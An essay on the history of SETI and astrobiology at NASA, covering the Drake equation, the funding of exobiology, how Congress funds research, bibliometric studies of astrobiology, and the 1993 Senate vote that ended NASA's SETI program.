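# SETI, Astrobiology and the Institutional Acceptance of Speculative Research

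## The two fields and how American space research is funded

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to detect other technological civilizations, mostly by looking for their signals or other effects of their technology. Astrobiology is the study of the origin, evolution, distribution and future of life in the universe, and most of it concerns microbes, planets and chemistry. NASA, the American space agency, has funded both. Congress ended NASA's SETI program in 1993, a year after it began observing, but by 1998 NASA was setting up an astrobiology institute. Neither field has ever had a confirmed discovery of alien life. The contrast interests people in fields such as AI safety (research on preventing serious harm from AI systems), whose critics also doubt that the subject matter exists.

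### What SETI looks for, and why by radio

SETI's method comes from *Searching for Interstellar Communications* (1959), a short paper by the Cornell University physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison. They assumed that some older civilization was already trying to reach Earth, and used a process of elimination to work out which channel it would pick. Only electromagnetic waves cross the galaxy without losing their direction or spreading out in time. A planet's atmosphere may absorb the lowest radio frequencies and much of what lies above about 30,000 megahertz. Light and gamma rays would require either enormous transmitting power or very complicated equipment.

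That left radio, from about 1 to 10,000 megahertz, a band still far too wide to search for a faint signal at an unknown frequency. So they looked for a frequency that any civilization with radio astronomy would know, and chose 1,420 megahertz, where neutral hydrogen emits. They proposed starting with the nearest Sun-like stars and listening for pulses in a sequence such as small prime numbers.

The weak point is the opening assumption. The two men openly wrote that no theory could yet reliably estimate how often planets form, life begins or scientific societies arise. They also thought that Mars very probably had life. They argued for searching anyway because "if we never search the chance of success is zero", but that is true of any search and does not show that this one is worth its cost. Neither was a radio astronomer, and Morrison recalled in the magazine *Cosmic Search* that they had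 to read up on the subject for a few weeks. In *Twenty-Five Years of the Search for Extraterrestrial Communications*, he called the paper "an original if rather eccentric contribution".

Frank Drake, a young radio astronomer, had reached the same idea on his own. On 8 April 1960 he turned the 85-foot telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, toward two nearby stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, and listened around 1,420 megahertz, one frequency at a time. He named the experiment Project Ozma. The historian Stephen Garber, writing in Vakoch's collection *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2014), reports that Drake picked up one non-random pattern in about two months of listening and traced it to a secret military radar. Ozma found no extraterrestrial signals, but it cost little and showed that an astronomer could carry out such a search with existing equipment.

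### The Drake equation

In 1961 Drake needed an agenda for a small meeting at Green Bank, the first scientific conference on SETI. He listed what one would have to know to predict the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, N, and multiplied the items together:

N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning | Guess in 1961 | Measured now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R∗ | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 | Yes |
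| fp | Fraction of those stars with planets | 0.2 to 0.5 | Yes |
| ne | Planets suitable for life, per star with planets | 1 to 5 | Roughly |
| fl | Fraction of suitable planets where life appears | 1 | No |
| fi | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 1 | No |
| fc | Fraction of those that produce detectable signals | 0.1 to 0.2 | No |
| L | Years for which a civilization stays detectable | 1,000 to 100 million | No |

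Multiplying the first six factors gives the number of new detectable civilizations per year. Multiplying that rate by L gives the number transmitting at any one time. If one appears each year and each transmits for 10,000 years, N is 10,000, which was Drake's estimate.

The lowest guesses in the table give an N of 20 and the highest give 50 million, a 2.5-million-fold spread. L alone contributes a factor of 100,000. The group at Green Bank concluded that N was roughly equal to L, so the answer depended almost entirely on how long civilizations last, and astronomers know no more about that than anyone else.

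According to *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013), only one factor in the Drake equation, the rate of star formation, rested on data in 1961. Astronomers now have measurements for the first three, according to *Beyond the Drake Equation* (2023), and *The DRAKE mission* (2022) puts the second, the fraction of stars with planets, close to 1. The third is less certain than the first two because researchers still disagree about how far from a star a planet can be and remain habitable. The fourth, the fraction of habitable planets where life arises, has not been measured, but the two later works suggest that a telescope survey of the atmospheres of rocky planets might help by finding gases that living things produce.

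Nobody has a comparable plan for the last three factors of the Drake equation. *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026) calls computing N largely an academic exercise, useful as a reminder of our ignorance. Gertz (2021) goes further in *The Drake Equation at 60*, abandoning or redefining every factor because, in Gertz's view, the equation cannot yield N at all. That seems right as long as the last factors remain unknown, but the criticism applies to what later enthusiasts made of the formula. Drake wrote it as an agenda, and he said himself that it had taken no deep intellectual effort.

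The equation also marks the boundary between the two fields. Astrobiologists want to know how many worlds have life, which is the product of the factors up to fl, and better telescopes may one day answer that. The other three factors belong to SETI, and the only obvious way to get data on them is to find intelligent life.

### Exobiology, before it was astrobiology

From about 1960, NASA used the name exobiology for research on the origin of life and on life beyond Earth. The field owed its place in the space program largely to Joshua Lederberg, a bacterial geneticist who won a Nobel Prize in 1958. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Lederberg worried that spacecraft would carry microbes to the Moon and planets and spoil any chance of finding native life there. *The Living Universe* (Dick and Strick, 2004), a history of NASA's work in the field, describes how he warned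 a hundred or more prominent scientists of the danger in memos that December. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, soon put him in charge of its panel on extraterrestrial life.

Lederberg was using the word "exobiology" in letters by June 1959, and his *Exobiology* (1960), an article in the journal Science, put it into print. The word linked the chemistry of life's origin, a laboratory subject with almost no money, to the search for life on other planets. The two subjects had had little to do with each other, but Lederberg reasoned that one must know what conditions life needs in order to start before deciding where to look for it. Dick and Strick add that he felt sure NASA would fund both.

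In March 1959 NASA gave Wolf Vishniac, a Yale microbiologist, $4,485 to start building a detector for microbes in alien soil. A year later the agency opened a Life Sciences office, whose work included exobiology. By fiscal year 1963 NASA was spending $17.5 million on life sciences, including exobiology, and $3.5 million more on medical science, about half of what the National Science Foundation spent in the same areas. It also provided nearly $2 million for a building at Berkeley. NASA trained young scientists at its Ames Research Center in California, where the exobiology division had a scientific staff of sixty by July 1970.

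Many biologists objected to exobiology. George Gaylord Simpson, a leading evolutionist, complained that it "has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists" and was drawing money away from more realistic work. SETI's critics later made much the same complaint, so it alone cannot explain why SETI lost its funding and exobiology did not.

The biggest test came in 1976, when the two Viking landers reached Mars carrying biology experiments that had cost $100 million. One experiment added a nutrient containing radioactive carbon to Martian soil and tested for the radioactive gas that microbes would give off as they digested it. The National Library of Medicine's *Launching a New Science*, a short account of Lederberg's part in the work, calls the data on microbial life inconclusive. The field slumped, but Dick and Strick report that NASA kept a grant program going at about $10 million a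 year through the 1980s and kept the laboratory at Ames, the largest of its kind in the world. The Viking biology experiments alone cost more than NASA's entire SETI effort up to 1993, which Dick and Strick put at some $55 million and John Billingham, who ran it, puts at just under $78 million in his chapter of Vakoch's collection.

When NASA adopted the name "astrobiology" in the mid-1990s, it was expanding a program it already had. *Astrobiology* (Voytek, Billings and Gronstal, 2021), NASA's own illustrated history, treats the earlier and later work as a single program that began in 1960 and expanded in the 1990s. Any explanation of astrobiology's success that starts in 1996 leaves out more than thirty-five years of grants, laboratories and trained people.

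### How money reaches a field, and where it can stop

An American space project depends on a decision that Congress makes again every year. The steps run roughly in this order:

1. **Request.** NASA settles its plans with the White House budget office, and the president sends Congress a budget request for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October.
2. **Authorization.** Committees in the House and Senate that oversee science write bills permitting programs and setting ceilings on them. These bills provide no money.
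3. **Appropriation.** The appropriations committees, working through subcommittees, draft the bills that do provide it. In the early 1990s NASA shared its bill with housing and veterans' programs and competed with them for the same pot.
4. **Floor amendment.** When a bill reaches the full House or Senate, a member can propose striking out a single program. A simple majority is enough, and nobody has to hold a hearing first.
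5. **Conference.** Members of both chambers reconcile their two versions. Each chamber then votes on the result, and the president signs or vetoes the whole bill.
6. **Call for proposals.** NASA announces which subjects it will fund, researchers apply, panels of other scientists rate the applications (peer review), and NASA officials choose among them.

A field can lose its funding at any of these steps, and SETI had trouble at most of them. In 1981, an amendment by Senator William Proxmire removed its funding for the following year. Funding resumed in fiscal year 1983, after Hans Mark, then NASA's deputy administrator, called a meeting that put SETI into the next budget request, and the astronomer Carl Sagan and others persuaded Proxmire not to oppose it again. Garber writes that shortly before the program's 1992 launch, the science committees of both chambers and the House Appropriations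 Committee all tried to cancel it, but a Senate appropriations subcommittee rescued it. In 1993, the conference accepted another floor amendment, which ended the program.

Peer review comes at the end of this chain, and it protects a field less than scientists might hope. Reviewers for the National Science Foundation had approved SETI's observing plans for the radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. The astronomers' ten-year surveys published in 1982 and 1991 had also recommended SETI, but senators did not have to follow the reviewers or the surveys.

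Research can also continue despite scientists' disapproval. From 1959 onward, Stanley Miller and Harold Urey, two of the best-known chemists in the field, attacked Sidney Fox's theory of how the first cells formed. But NASA officials found the work promising and funded Fox's institute for decades. Dick and Strick raise the question of whether he would have lost his standing much sooner without that support.

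An agency can exclude a subject less visibly at the last step by leaving it off the list of topics in its call for proposals. Then nobody can apply to study it, and there is no vote for anyone to notice or contest. The agency can reverse the exclusion just as quietly if it later changes its mind. NASA now says it is still very much interested in technosignatures, the observable signs of technology made by non-human intelligence.

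The structure of the funding probably mattered as well. SETI was a named project, so an opponent could find it easily, and it never took more than about 0.1 percent of NASA's budget, so few contractors had a reason to lobby for it. Exobiology money went out in many grants to many universities, alongside planetary missions that had their own supporters, so one amendment could not have removed it all as easily.

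### Timeline, 1959 to 2026

- **March 1959:** NASA awards its first exobiology grant.
- **September 1959:** Cocconi and Morrison publish their paper.
- **March 1960:** NASA opens its Life Sciences office.
- **April 1960:** Drake begins Project Ozma.
- **August 1960:** Lederberg's article on exobiology appears in Science.
- **1961:** Drake presents his equation at Green Bank.
- **1971:** A summer study at Ames designs Project Cyclops, a giant SETI telescope array.
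- **August 1974:** The SETI group at Ames receives its first NASA funding.
- **1976:** The Viking landers test Martian soil for life.
- **1978:** Senator William Proxmire gives SETI a "Golden Fleece" award.
- **1981:** Congress removes SETI's funding for fiscal year 1982.
- **1982:** Congress restores SETI's funding for fiscal year 1983.
- **1984:** The SETI Institute opens in California.
- **October 1992:** NASA's High Resolution Microwave Survey (HRMS) begins observing.
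- **September 1993:** The Senate votes to end HRMS.
- **March 1994:** NASA closes its SETI program.
- **1995:** Astronomers discover a planet orbiting the star 51 Pegasi.
- **1996:** The word "astrobiology" enters NASA's strategic plan.
- **August 1996:** Scientists report possible fossils in the Martian meteorite ALH84001.
- **1998:** NASA founds the NASA Astrobiology Institute (NAI).
- **April 2000:** Ames hosts the first Astrobiology Science Conference.
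- **March 2009:** NASA launches the Kepler planet-hunting telescope.
- **2010:** Astronomers in 15 countries mark Ozma's fiftieth anniversary with joint observations.
- **July 2015:** Private donors announce the Breakthrough Listen search.
- **September 2018:** NASA holds a workshop on technosignatures in Houston.
- **December 2019:** NASA ends the NAI.
- **February 2021:** The Perseverance rover lands on Mars.
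- **September 2025:** NASA announces a potential biosignature (a sign of past or present life) in a Martian rock.
- **March 2026:** *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports that the equation still has no clear estimates.

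## What it means for a field to be accepted

Billingham, who ran SETI at NASA, thought the scientific community had accepted SETI by 1984. Garber partly agrees, writing that no major scientific organization seriously disputed its approach. But he also finds that neither biologists nor astronomers backed SETI wholeheartedly when Congress moved against it in 1993. Both men can be right, because people use "accepted" in at least five senses, and a field can be accepted in some of them but not others.

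| Kind of acceptance | What it looks like | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Expert committees recommend the research | The next committee, perhaps ten years later |
| Political tolerance | Legislators vote for the money, or at least leave it alone | A majority in any later year |
| Agency program | Officials give the subject staff, a budget and calls for proposals | The agency's managers, or Congress |
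| Academic home | Universities and publishers provide posts, degrees and journals | Many separate departments and publishers, usually slowly |
| Belief | Scientists think the central claim is true | Nobody, except by evidence or argument |

Everything here except belief is institutional acceptance, meaning a field's standing in budgets, posts, journals, degrees and official research strategies.

Support for SETI is easy to confuse with belief in alien civilizations. The astronomer Robert Rood and the physicist James Trefil used the Drake equation to estimate a 3 percent chance of other intelligent life in the galaxy. Rood still favored SETI, on the grounds that theory could not settle the matter, and later did some himself. Someone could also believe in alien civilizations and oppose the program. Billingham remembers astronomers who saw SETI as a rival for funds, and people who kept asking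 why NASA did not wait for signal-processing equipment to get cheaper.

### SETI had the experts but no discipline

About every ten years, a National Academy of Sciences committee of astronomers recommends what the government should fund next, in a report called a decadal survey. The survey for the 1970s was the first with encouraging words about SETI. It began to appear in 1972, two years before NASA gave the group at Ames any money, so SETI had this endorsement before it had a program.

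Much stronger support came in 1982, the year after Senator Proxmire's amendment. The new decadal survey listed SETI among seven "Moderate New Programs" for the 1980s. The committee wanted modest support over a long period and a project open to scientists in general. That year Carl Sagan also published a petition in Science with 70 signatures, seven of them from Nobel Prize winners. The signers included eminent scientists from well outside astronomy, such as the chemist Linus Pauling and the biologists David Baltimore and Stephen Jay Gould. The signers, who did not have to believe there was anything to find, called for a coordinated worldwide search and argued that no reasoning in advance could substitute for looking.

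These endorsements had an effect, mostly inside NASA. Billingham reports that Gerald Soffen, the new head of life sciences at NASA headquarters, was encouraged by the growing scientific support and agreed to fund the first of five years of development work.

The 1991 survey was more guarded. Its radio astronomy panel called SETI exciting and valid science, and proposed a university research program to run alongside NASA's. The main report also called the search very exciting, but added that the "speculative nature of the subject" required especially innovative technology and careful peer review. Some critics read this as faint praise. Garber attributes the tone to the committee's membership, mostly conventional nighttime astronomers, with Drake as the notable exception. SETI could meet most of these requirements, since its plans for Arecibo had already passed peer review, but opponents could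 now quote the report's phrase about the subject's speculative nature.

These endorsements were not fully independent of SETI's advocates. Drake played a major role in preparing the 1972 passage. The 1982 committee's special subcommittee on SETI consulted him and two leaders of the NASA effort, Barney Oliver and Jill Tarter. Drake then served on the 1991 committee, and the petition was Sagan's own project. This was not improper, since the people who know a subject usually draft the pages about it, but it makes the endorsements weaker evidence of wide enthusiasm than a list of them would suggest. Other astronomers were willing to let the advocates' case through, but that does not show they would have fought for it.

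By 1990 SETI was also an approved NASA project, with 140 people working on it at Ames and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Its political position was much less secure. Shortly before observations began in 1992, Veggeberg wrote in *NASA search for extraterrestrials faces uncertain funding future* that members of Congress singled the program out for attack almost every year. Some people on Capitol Hill tolerated it for reasons unrelated to its scientific merits. Kevin Kelly, a Senate staffer with little enthusiasm for SETI, thought that getting children and their parents excited about science was enough to justify it.

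SETI lacked an academic home. It used the tools of radio astronomy to pursue a question about life, and neither radio astronomers nor biologists thought of it as part of their field. One observer told Garber that the average radio astronomer considered it a distraction. When NASA moved the program from its life sciences division to its solar system division in 1992, some planetary scientists complained that it did not "come with its own money". Others did not want SETI's political troubles to taint their own work.

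SETI had some of the outward signs of a discipline. The International Astronautical Congress had held review sessions on it since 1972, the journal Acta Astronautica had published special issues, and the International Astronomical Union set up a commission on bioastronomy in 1984. Universities also ran searches, and Ohio State's, which lasted from 1973 to 1995, continued through the year when NASA had no SETI money and after HRMS ended. But commissions and special issues do not provide jobs, and very few people outside SETI's own staff expected to lose anything if the program ended.

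### Astrobiology's journals, conferences and degrees

Astrobiology acquired most of its institutions within about six years:

| Founded | Institution | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | *Space Life Sciences*, a journal | Became *Origins of Life* in 1974; *Discover Life* since 2024 |
| 1996 | Astrobiology team at the European Space Agency | Workshops followed in 2001 |
| 1998 | NASA Astrobiology Institute (NAI) | Ended in 2019 |
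| November 1999 | Centro de Astrobiología, Madrid | Associate member of the NAI from 2000 |
| April 2000 | Astrobiology Science Conference | The second, in 2002, drew 700 scientists |
| 2000 | Cardiff Centre for Astrobiology | Closed in 2011 |
| 2001 | *Astrobiology*, a journal | Still publishing |
| 2002 | *International Journal of Astrobiology* | Still publishing |

The Madrid center was the first astrobiology organization outside the United States to associate itself with the NAI, according to Parro, Mas-Hesse and colleagues (2020) in *Introduction—Centro de Astrobiología*. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* treats the NAI's founding as the start of the field's rapid spread abroad. The dates fit this, except for the European Space Agency's team, which came two years before the NAI.

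A name and a meeting had not been enough to establish astrobiology as a field before. *Is it the first use of the word Astrobiology ?* (2012) traces the word, in its present sense, to an article that appeared a few years before 1941. The first American symposium on astrobiology took place in 1957, though the speakers also covered topics such as the physiological problems of observing through a telescope.

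Astronomers were slow to accept the search for life in the universe as part of their field, even after NASA had funded it for decades. *Evolution of the problem "search for life in the Universe"* (2012) traces the subject through the keywords in the bibliographies that astronomers used to find each other's papers. In 1949 the editors of the standard German bibliography filed "life in the universe" under miscellaneous writings, along with works on astronomy and stamp collecting. "Astrobotany" was a keyword for a few years around 1950, mostly because of one Soviet scientist, Tikhov, and a section devoted to the subject at Alma-Ata. The keyword then disappeared, which suggests that posts and publications can be fragile when they depend on a single group. As late as 2000, the last volume of *Astronomy and Astrophysics Abstracts* had no keyword for astrobiology, exobiology or bioastronomy. *Astrophysics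 in 2006* (2007), part of a series that reviews each year's work in astronomy, describes the astrobiology section added in the previous edition as filling a gap.

Degrees are the least developed part of astrobiology as an academic field. *Collaborative interdisciplinary astrobiology research* (Taşkın and Aydinoglu, 2015) credits the NAI with helping to establish new astrobiology programs. But the ten most productive researchers in its sample had doctorates in established subjects such as geophysics, astronomy and biochemistry, and none in astrobiology. Most of them probably trained before astrobiology doctorates were offered. Newcomers also had a lot to learn outside their own subjects, and *The Astrobiology Primer* (2006) was an attempt to give biologists, astronomers, chemists and geologists some common background knowledge.

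### What the counts of papers show

In *The emergence of astrobiology* (2023), the philosopher Christophe Malaterre and the computer scientist Francis Lareau tried to measure how the field emerged. They applied a topic model to all 3,698 research articles that the three journals in the table had published up to 2020. This statistical method finds sets of words that tend to appear together. Each set is a "topic", and the model treats each article as a mixture of topics in different proportions. After inspecting models with other numbers of topics, they settled on 25 and named each one by looking at its most common words and some of the articles. They found that the emphasis had moved from the origin of life toward space and planetary science.

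In a follow-up study, *Fifty years of astrobiology*, Malaterre and Lareau (2025) averaged the topics of each author's articles and grouped authors with similar profiles, decade by decade. Chemists working on the origin of life dominated through the 1990s. In the 2000s new groups appeared, working on habitability, on microfossils and on "big questions" such as whether life exists elsewhere. Between the 1970s and the 2010s the number of articles rose about fivefold and the number of authors about tenfold. The increase in articles works out to just under 5 percent a year, a rate that Malaterre and Lareau call comparable to what other studies have found.

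The shift in topics may also partly reflect which journals were in the set. Until about 2001 every article came from one journal, whose editor, Cyril Ponnamperuma, had refocused it on the origin of life. Malaterre and Lareau use his decision to explain why space biologists vanish from their results in the 1980s. The same reasoning applies to the change after 2000, when two new journals with a wider scope opened. Planetary scientists would have appeared in the data then even if they had been publishing the same work elsewhere for years.

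Another of their figures seems to count against the idea of a settled community. Since 2000, about 95 percent of authors have been what they call transients, who publish once and do not return, compared with roughly 60 percent in other fields. They suggest that many are doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Their counting method may explain part of the gap. They divide the credit for each article equally among its authors, and seem to class as transient anyone whose shares add up to one article or less. By that rule, a scientist with three articles, each written with three colleagues, would be a transient. The figure will therefore rise as teams get larger, even if people are not leaving the field.

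Taşkın and Aydinoglu selected papers by funding rather than by journal, collecting the 1,210 peer-reviewed papers that NAI teams listed in their annual reports for 2008 to 2012. The papers appeared in 221 journals, with 161 in the *Astrophysical Journal* and only 48, or 4 percent, in *Astrobiology*. Of the 464 papers in journals classed as astronomy and astrophysics, 84 percent were in journals with no other classification, and geology was the only subject connecting astronomy to the rest of the network. So NAI researchers published mostly for colleagues in their own disciplines, and any study confined to the three specialist journals misses most of their work.

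The NAI paid for this study, but the results are not flattering enough to make that a concern. A bigger problem is that five of the ten most-cited papers on its list date from before 2008, so the sample does not quite fit its description. It also leaves out work that NASA funded through other grants, such as those from its exobiology program.

Neither study can show how much of astrobiology was old work under a new label. The most-cited paper on the NAI list describes a database of how molecules absorb light, which would have been just as useful without the term "astrobiology". Scientists who needed a grant had every reason to use the term, and a count of papers does not show what they would have done without the label.

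Counts also depend heavily on the search terms. *Marine Science Can Contribute to the Search for Extra-Terrestrial Life* reports no more than four papers a year in the Scopus database until 1997, followed by steady growth. Yet the journal that began as *Space Life Sciences* alone averaged about 30 articles a year between 1968 and 2020. The graph in *Domains of life sciences in spacefaring* shows a long, consistent rise instead of a late takeoff, but it plots the cumulative total, which can never fall. Aydinoglu and Taşkın's later study, summarized in NASA's *A bibliometric analysis of origins of life research*, reached 5,647 publications by including "prebiotic chemistry" and "origins of life" as keywords. Much of that work would have been done whatever the field was called. A better test would be to follow individual scientists from the early 1990s into the 2000s and check whether their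 topics changed or only their keywords.

### A discipline or a funding category?

From this, a skeptic could raise the serious objection that astrobiology is a heading under which NASA pays for other disciplines. Most of its researchers trained in those disciplines and still publish in their journals. *The laws of the evolution of research fields* (2018) attributes 80 percent of astrobiology's output in Scopus to five of those disciplines. Taşkın and Aydinoglu themselves compare astrobiology to an "umbrella term", and they found no author who was prominent across the whole network. They also cite William Brazelton and Woodruff Sullivan (2009), who used citations in the two newer journals to compare astrobiology with the emergence of geology and found that astrobiology was still interdisciplinary and had not become a self-contained specialty.

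Dick and Strick give the best reply to the relabeling charge. They regard exobiology as a new discipline that NASA created by merging separate lines of research, and they argue that NASA funded interdisciplinary work that had great difficulty getting money from the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health. They credit the program with ideas including Carl Woese's division of all life into three domains and Lynn Margulis's theory that complex cells arose when simpler ones began living inside others. If they are right, the new label changed what scientists did, and the charge fails for at least part of the field.

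The NAI's closure partly tests whether astrobiology is only a funding category, since such a category should shrink when the funder shuts its main institute. *Reviews in astrobiology* (Fairén, 2023) calls the NAI "now defunct", but it also introduces five new review articles and describes progress in the field as very rapid. The journals have also continued. But the NAI was never NASA's only source of astrobiology grants, so nobody has yet seen how the field would do without the agency.

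The skeptic seems mostly right about what astrobiology is but wrong to think it a weakness, at least politically. A geologist or astronomer with an astrobiology grant has a department, a professional society and journals that will survive the loss of the label, and also has a good reason to defend the label while it brings in funding. Some of the same professions endorsed SETI, but very few of their members had that kind of reason to defend it.

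## The giggle factor and the cancellation of NASA's SETI program

In 1992, a year before Congress ended NASA's SETI program, congressional staffers told Veggeberg that SETI's problem was the "giggle factor", the tendency of a subject to provoke laughter, which lets opponents dismiss it without arguing its merits. Because the staffers said this before the cancellation, it is better evidence than most of what people said afterward. Scientists who have lost their funding would naturally rather blame jokes than a weak case, but these staffers did not work on SETI, and the program had not yet lost its funding.

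Still, SETI's opponents mixed their jokes with other objections. Working out how much damage the laughter did means separating them first.

### Jokes, doubts and costs

Scientific doubt comes with reasons that someone can check. In 1980 Frank Tipler, a mathematician at Tulane University, published "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist". Rood and Trefil put the chance of other intelligent life in the galaxy at 3 percent. They argued that humans can almost build space colonies already, so an older civilization would have built them long ago, as its home planet grew crowded and ran short of resources. Each colony would found more, and they estimated that colonies would fill the galaxy in 30 million years. That is very short compared with the galaxy's age, yet nobody seems to have arrived.

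In SETI's defense, Sagan calculated that a civilization would need 5 billion years to fill the galaxy, more than 160 times as long as critics had estimated. Drake and Barney Oliver argued that travel between stars takes so much energy that civilizations would use radio instead.

The biologist Ernst Mayr raised a different doubt in a debate with Sagan published in 1996. He pointed out that some 50 billion species have evolved on Earth and only one has developed technology. As Garber recounts it, Sagan replied that only a search could settle the question, and Mayr answered that a search with practically no chance of success was not worth making. Mayr rudely called SETI a waste of time, but he gave his reasons, and he and Sagan disagreed about whether anyone knows the odds.

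A critic could object to SETI's cost without disputing its science. In 1990 Representative Ronald Machtley, a Rhode Island Republican, said, "We cannot spend money on curiosity today when we have a deficit." SETI's supporters could address this complaint with financial arguments, though Machtley might have found them inadequate. New communications satellites were filling the radio spectrum with interference, so postponing the search until the budget improved would make it more expensive. The Federal Aviation Administration was also interested in adapting SETI's signal analyzers for air traffic control.

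SETI also suffered from its association with UFOs. Newspapers lumped it in with flying saucers and "little green men", although radio astronomers were examining distant stars and had no interest in reported sightings.

In 1990, Representative Silvio Conte of Massachusetts made a joke that combined several of these. He said he did not want to spend millions looking for evidence of aliens when 75 cents would buy a tabloid at the supermarket. The remark compares prices and refers to UFO stories, but it is not an argument, since it works only if HRMS and the tabloid offer the same thing.

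### Why a joke is hard to answer

Ridiculing SETI was easy because nobody expects a senator to support a joke about Martians with evidence. A scientific objection would have required explaining why the peer reviewers and the astronomers' surveys were wrong.

Ridicule also earns press coverage, and few newspapers would give a careful explanation of signal processing as much prominence. Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada, who ended the program, announced that "The Great Martian Chase may finally come to an end", and Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018) was still quoting him 25 years later. The Independent, a British newspaper, opened its report on the cancellation with a joke that ET should not bother phoning because Earth's telephone no longer worked. It then repeated Bryan's line and his complaint that NASA had yet to bag a little green man.

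Defenders of a ridiculed program have to decide whether to answer the jokes. A scientist who explains that HRMS was not looking for Martians keeps Martians in the conversation, but laughing along seems to concede the point. SETI's researchers understood this danger and, Garber writes, tried to keep the discussion away from "little green men", which meant answering short jokes with long explanations.

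SETI was especially vulnerable because every search had found nothing. Jill Tarter, the project scientist for HRMS, complained that the program had to ask Congress for more money on the basis of previous "failures". When Bryan mocked HRMS for catching nothing, it had been running for about eleven months of a planned ten years. Its targeted search of nearby stars had completed 200 hours of observations. Some signals had looked promising at first, but none had persisted.

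People could make the same mistake without joking. In February 1994 John Gibbons, President Clinton's science adviser, said that scientists had already listened a lot and would probably have heard anything obvious by then. He had the facts of the search wrong, but ridicule did not directly cause his mistake.

### Proxmire listened to the scientists

William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, gave his "Golden Fleece" awards to projects he considered a waste of taxpayers' money. SETI received one in February 1978. Billingham recalls that "our funding suffered accordingly", but the budget figures in Garber's chapter do not fit this account very well. SETI's funding fell from $400,000 in fiscal year 1977 to $130,000 in fiscal year 1978, but fiscal year 1978 had begun in October 1977, four months before the award. Funding then rose to $300,000 in 1979 and $500,000 in 1980. Proxmire may have discouraged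 NASA from asking for more, but the award did not stop the program from growing.

Proxmire's 1981 amendment stopped the program for a year, and his case for it relied on more than mockery. Barry Perlman, an amateur astronomer in Florida, wrote to him to object. Proxmire replied in a letter dated 2 November 1981, enclosing a copy of his speech, and Perlman sent the letter on to Cosmic Search. Perlman supported SETI, so he had no reason to make the senator sound more thoughtful than he was. By Perlman's account, Proxmire doubted that anyone would detect a signal, decode it or find it useful, and quoted heavily from Tipler's papers to show that the "best" scientists thought there was nobody to find.

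Senator Proxmire is a poor example of the giggle factor, even though he is the politician best known for making fun of research. His objection to SETI was an argument about the evidence, so Sagan could answer it, and he talked Proxmire out of opposing the program.

### What the program cost

SETI stayed small for most of its life at NASA and then grew very quickly. Garber and Billingham give different figures, in millions of dollars:

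| Fiscal year | Garber | Billingham | In Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 0.14 | | |
| 1976 | 0.31 | | |
| 1977 | 0.40 | | |
| 1978 | 0.13 | | Golden Fleece award |
| 1979 | 0.30 | | |
| 1980 | 0.50 | | |
| 1981 | 1.90 | | |
| 1982 | 0 | | Proxmire's amendment takes effect |
| 1983 | 1.80 | 1.65 | Congress restores the money |
| 1984 | 1.50 | about 1.5 | |
| 1985 | 1.51 | about 1.5 | |
| 1986 | 1.57 | about 1.5 | |
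| 1987 | 2.18 | about 1.5 | |
| 1988 | 2.40 | just under 3 | |
| 1989 | 2.26 | | |
| 1990 | 4.23 | 6.0 | |
| 1991 | 11.50 | 16.8 | Machtley and Conte attack the request |
| 1992 | 12.25 | 17.5 | |
| 1993 | 12.00 | | Committees try to cancel it |
| **Total** | **56.9** | **just under 78** | |

Garber got his numbers from a policy analyst at NASA headquarters, and they add up correctly. Billingham, who ran the program, may have included other support in his. From 1985 onward, another NASA office helped pay for engineering at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and let SETI use part of the agency's network of tracking antennas. That support could account for some of the $21 million difference, though neither man explains it.

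On both counts the budget nearly tripled between 1990 and 1991, as NASA moved from designing equipment to building it. The projected cost of the whole search had also risen, from $73.5 million in the 1987 plan to $108 million in the 1990 plan. A member of Congress looking for waste would have had little reason to notice a program costing $2 million a year, but a request for $12 million after a budget of $4.2 million was easier to spot.

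### Attacks that failed, 1990 to 1992

Machtley and Conte were objecting to that increase. Although Conte was the senior Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, SETI received $11.5 million of the $12 million that President George H. W. Bush had requested, or about 96 percent. Ridicule from a powerful member was not enough to end the program in 1990.

The program, by then renamed HRMS, was in greater danger in 1992, when a Senate appropriations subcommittee had to save it. Garber gives part of the credit to Senator Jake Garn of Utah, who had flown on the Space Shuttle in 1985. Garn spoke eloquently about how his religious convictions related to the question of intelligent life elsewhere. The program lost his support in the Senate when he left office in January 1993.

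### 22 September 1993

Bryan offered his amendment, which prohibited spending on HRMS, as the Senate was finishing NASA's spending bill for fiscal year 1994. He based his case on the deficit and, according to Billingham, said the same money could build 150 houses in Nevada. That works out to about $80,000 a house. This was an ordinary argument about priorities, and it had some force because the same bill covered housing programs. But the Senate's official description of the amendment mentions only the ban, not a transfer of money to housing.

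The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993) describes "rather impassioned speeches" for the program by Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, Phil Gramm of Texas, and Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA. Gramm was one of the Senate's best-known deficit cutters, but he evidently did not think that worry about the deficit required him to vote against SETI.

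The Senate adopted Bryan's amendment, although the bulletin gives the vote "to terminate the program" as 23-77, which reads as a defeat. Those numbers come from a motion to table the amendment, which would have killed it without a direct vote. Only 23 senators voted to table it and 77 voted against, and the Senate then adopted the amendment without another roll call. The record therefore does not show exactly how many senators would have voted to end HRMS in a direct vote. The number was probably close to 77, since anyone who wanted to save the program had every reason to support the motion to table.

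SETI's leaders never got to put their case to Bryan. Tarter told Garber that she and others had worked with NASA's legislative office for more than a year to arrange a meeting between the senator and Wesley Huntress, NASA's head of space science. Bryan's office finally called at the last minute, when nobody from the agency was available. Garber's claim that Bryan refused to meet anyone connected with SETI is slightly stronger than this account supports, and the account comes only from SETI's side. Still, Bryan apparently thought he already had all the information he needed.

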